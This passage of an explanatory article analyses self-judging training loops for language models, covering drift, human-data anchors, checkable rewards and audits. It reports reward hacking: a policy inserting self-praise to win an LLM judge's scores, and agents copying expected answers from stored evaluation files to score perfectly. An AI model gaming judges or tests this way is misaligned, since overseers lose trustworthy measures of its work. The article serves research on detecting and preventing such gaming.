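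Part of the decline may also be due to chance. The test had 190 prompts with 580 answers, which makes about 600 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about two points. Chance could produce a fall of 3.7 points, but the jump of 8.9 points between the first and second rounds is much harder to explain that way.

### Keeping human data in every round

A simple recursion shows what a permanent share of human data does. Suppose that judging and training together push the average answer 100 characters beyond whatever length the model had before. Let $d_t$ be the total drift from the human average after $t$ rounds and $b$ the push in each round. If a fixed share $\alpha$ of the training data is always human, that share has no drift and the rest has $d_t+b$, so

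$$d_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)(d_t+b), \qquad \text{which settles at } \frac{(1-\alpha)\,b}{\alpha}$$

With 20% human data, the drift never exceeds 400 characters. With none, it grows by 100 in every round.

Developers could instead accumulate data, so that the original human batch stays in the pool and each round adds a batch of the same size from the model. The new batch makes up a smaller part of the pool each time, and round $t$ adds only $b/(t+1)$ to the drift. The three policies compare as follows:

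| After round | Replace all data | Accumulate | Always 20% human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 202 | 357 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 420 | 400 |

Accumulating data works well for the first ten rounds, but the pool grows without limit. The human batch is an eleventh of the pool after ten rounds and about 1% after a hundred, so it constrains the model less and less.

Accumulating data is enough to contain random errors, but containing a bias that pushes the same way every time requires a share of human data that doesn't shrink. Suppose each batch misses its target by an independent error with variance $v$. If each batch replaces the last, the total variance grows by $v$ every round. If batches accumulate, the total is $v(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots)$, which never exceeds $1.65v$.

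A fixed share $\alpha$ of human data may be too small to keep the drift bounded if the judge's bias is also growing. If the loop multiplies the existing drift by $g$ each round before adding the new push, the drift stays bounded only when $(1-\alpha)g < 1$. At $g=1.25$, this requires more than 20% human data. The idealized self-judge with $\beta=1$, whose log-odds double every round, would need more than 50%.

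These figures assume that a model reproduces the average of its training data. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so human preference pairs would affect the policy less directly, and the share needed in practice could be quite different. Among the experiments described here, only Yuan and colleagues' run without judging examples varies the amount of human labeling in a self-judging loop, and it compares just two amounts. None of the experiments varies the timing of the labels.

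### Checkable rewards beside a judge

In reinforcement learning, developers can anchor the reward by including a program's check. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent, such as what a terminal will print after a command. A language model scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The team multiplies the average by five, for a reward between 5 and 25. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and awards 0 or 25. The team combines the judge's score and the program's in a ratio of nine to one.

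During training, the policy learned to get higher scores from the judge by inserting self-praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or by repeating key terms from the judge's prompt. The team describes the program's check as a stable anchor against this behavior.

The anchor is fairly weak at nine to one. If the ratio means a weighted average, failing the check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, and a trick that raises the judge's average rating by 0.56 offsets that loss. The team's two other remedies probably matter at least as much. The judge's prompt now marks content that has only one correct form, and the judge scores it by exact match, so praise in that content doesn't raise the score. The team also extracts the prediction from the rest of the output before the judge sees it.

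The team also tried showing the judge the environment's real response and asking whether the current policy or its starting version had predicted it more closely. Learning was slow with this method, partly because the judge's preferences became unstable when both predictions were plausible but worded differently. A known answer is a much weaker anchor when a judge has to decide how well a prediction matches it.

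Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StraTA*, gave the judge far less weight. Their agents act in text-based environments such as a simulated household and an online shop. Each agent writes a strategy and acts on it, then the same model flags any steps that neither followed the strategy nor helped. The environment gives a reward of up to 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each flagged step loses 0.1. A flagged step in a quick success therefore still receives close to 0.9, well above any step in a failed attempt. The model receives no reward for its judging.

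The weight of the penalty had a large effect in the shop, where the researchers tested a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Penalty per flagged step | Success in the shop | Success in the household |
|---|---|---|
| No self-judgment | 64.6% | 87.9% |
| 0.01 | 73.3% | 84.5% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 88.6% |
| 1.0 | 61.8% | 87.1% |

With a penalty of 1, a flagged step in a successful attempt earns no more than an unflagged one in a failure, and the benefit in the shop disappears. More surprisingly, a penalty of 0.01 worked as well there as 0.1. This may be because the training method divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of attempts. If all attempts in a group have the same outcome, such as failure, the environment's reward is the same for all of them and can't anchor the training, so even a tiny penalty can determine which steps become more probable.

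The self-judge's accuracy also rose, from 72.6% to 90.1% over the first 50 training steps, measured against GPT-5.5's verdicts on 200 episodes at each point. The precision and recall that Xue and colleagues report imply that GPT-5.5 labeled 62% of the agent's steps faulty at the start and 31% later. A judge that always gave the more common verdict would have improved less, from 62% to 69%. The share of faulty steps the self-judge missed fell from 26% to 11%, and the share of sound steps it wrongly flagged fell from about 30% to 9%.

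This is encouraging evidence that a self-judge can improve when training also includes an outcome reward. But each version judged its own episodes, and a more competent agent's steps may be easier to judge. Having both versions judge the same episodes would show whether that explains the improvement. The reference judgments also came from another language model, so the figures don't measure agreement with people.

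A check can also work as a veto. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running loops in which one language model rewrites another's instructions, mostly for reviewing contracts, without changing any weights. A judge reviews each proposed rewrite, but mechanical rules can reject it even if the judge approves it, and the system reverses any rewrite that lowers the measured pass rate.

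In about 50 iterations, the checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. The judge had approved six of these, which then made performance worse, in one case lowering the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Because the checks act as a veto, no score from the judge can override them, as a high enough score could in a weighted average. But a strict check also blocks good changes whenever it is wrong.

### An audit that training never sees

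Developers can hold some labels back entirely and use them to compare the judge's verdicts with the truth. Suppose they draw $n$ of the policy's current answers at random and have people mark each one right or wrong. The judge's pass rate minus the human pass rate estimates the judge–truth gap, $p-a$. If judge and labelers disagree on a share $q$ of the answers, the standard error of this estimate is about $\sqrt{q/n}$. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

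$$g_{\min} \approx 2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}$$

With disagreement on 20% of answers, this gives:

| Labels per round | Smallest detectable gap | Smallest detectable growth between two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |

The numbers in the last column are larger because each round needs a fresh sample and both samples have errors. Detecting a two-point increase in bias from one round to the next would take about 7,800 labels per round. A small audit can catch a large bias. Zhou's starting model, whose judge overstated its accuracy by 51 points, would have failed an audit with a couple of dozen labels. But a bias that grows slowly can go unnoticed for many rounds. Comparing rounds that are further apart is a way to find it that takes less labeling than enlarging each round's sample.

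The average can also hide a bias in one kind of answer. If only 200 of the 1,000 labels cover unusually long answers, the smallest detectable gap for those answers is again about nine points. An audit that finds no cases also doesn't prove there are none. Xue and colleagues had GPT-5.5 search 200 episodes from each of two environments for agents that only pretended to follow their strategy, and it confirmed no cases. Even with a perfect auditor, finding no cases in 200 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

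An audit stops being independent once developers use it to choose between versions. Wahi tuned the instructions of a code-quality judge on 15 software directories that senior engineers had scored. (Another passage in Wahi's report gives the number as ten.) After tuning, the judge's score exactly matched the reference for 80% of these directories, but the same instructions produced exact matches for only 28 of the full set of 54, or 51.9%. If 12 of those 28 matches were among the 15 directories used for tuning, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

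Some of this drop could arise without deliberate tuning to the cases. If developers try ten equally good sets of instructions on 15 cases, and their errors are unrelated, the best one will look about 20 points better than it is. The labels also differed, because only the 15 directories had human scores. For the other 39, Wahi used scores from a model that had been within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average, which Wahi calls an example of the problem the report describes. So the 51.9% mostly measures agreement with another model.

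Wahi's best evidence that the rewrites generalize comes from a suite of 100 cases, 19 of which were held out. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on the held-out cases. However, the held-out gain amounts to two cases, and repeating an unchanged run could change a result by one case.

The policy must also have no access to the audit labels. In early runs, Wahi's agents could read a file system that held the results of earlier evaluations. They copied the expected answers from it and scored perfectly on 47 cases. In a sealed environment, the same system scored 68.1%. An authoring mistake exposed the cheating. One case required the agents to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, and they passed it, although no honest analysis would produce that answer. Wahi now plants such cases and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate.

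### Labels that go stale

A label on an old answer stays correct, but the answer becomes less typical of what the policy writes. If developers had kept testing Zhou's frozen judge on answers from before training, they would have seen the same false-positive rate and concluded nothing had changed. The old answers lacked the more convincing mistakes the policy had since learned to make.

Developers can still use old labels to test whether the judge has changed, and they can repeat that test without further human work. To find out whether the policy has learned to exploit the judge, they need human labels on new answers. A sensible audit would use both and spend most of the labeling budget on recent answers.

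The same applies to human labels in the training mix. If the human-labeled answers all date from before the first round, they keep the policy near its starting point, including its weaknesses. Newly labeled recent answers correct the mistakes the policy makes now, but they cost more because people have to keep labeling.

### When the labels are wrong

People have biases too. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators also chose the longer answer more often than not, and a policy that trains on such choices will learn some of that preference. Human labels can therefore keep a loop near human judgment, but they can't correct the biases in that judgment. They are still useful because the training loop doesn't increase the annotators' preference for length, even as the policy's answers get longer. Developers can measure that preference once on a fixed set of answers and then adjust for it.

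The second objection is harder to answer. Yuan and colleagues justified their loop partly by arguing that human preferences limit a model to roughly human performance, and that better models will need better feedback. An audit by weaker labelers can also give false alarms. Suppose a policy is right 90% of the time and labelers misjudge 10% of answers at random. The labelers will pass 82% of the answers, so a perfect judge will seem to overstate accuracy by eight points. If the labelers' mistakes aren't random, the audit can miss a real problem, because the wrong answers that the judge accepts may also convince the labelers.

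Checkable answers avoid this problem where they exist. A unit test is no less reliable when the programmer is more skilled than the test's author, although it may cover too little. People can also check some answers they couldn't have produced, such as solutions to Countdown puzzles or integrals, and a critic that points out possible flaws may help them check harder ones. For a long essay or strategic advice, developers have neither an exact check nor a labeler who is sure to be right. The best available anchor may be agreement among several experts, which will be slow and expensive to get.

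Labels derived from human reviews can be wrong even when the reviewers are right. In one of Wahi's contract suites, software converted reviewers' comments into labels and marked a clause as acceptable whenever a certain string was missing from the record. A reviewer had written that one agreement broke the rules because it lacked required tax clauses, but the software labeled it compliant. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge followed the label and counted the report as an error, and the optimizer removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions. Comparing the label with the reviewer's comment would have exposed the mistake before the optimizer changed the instructions.
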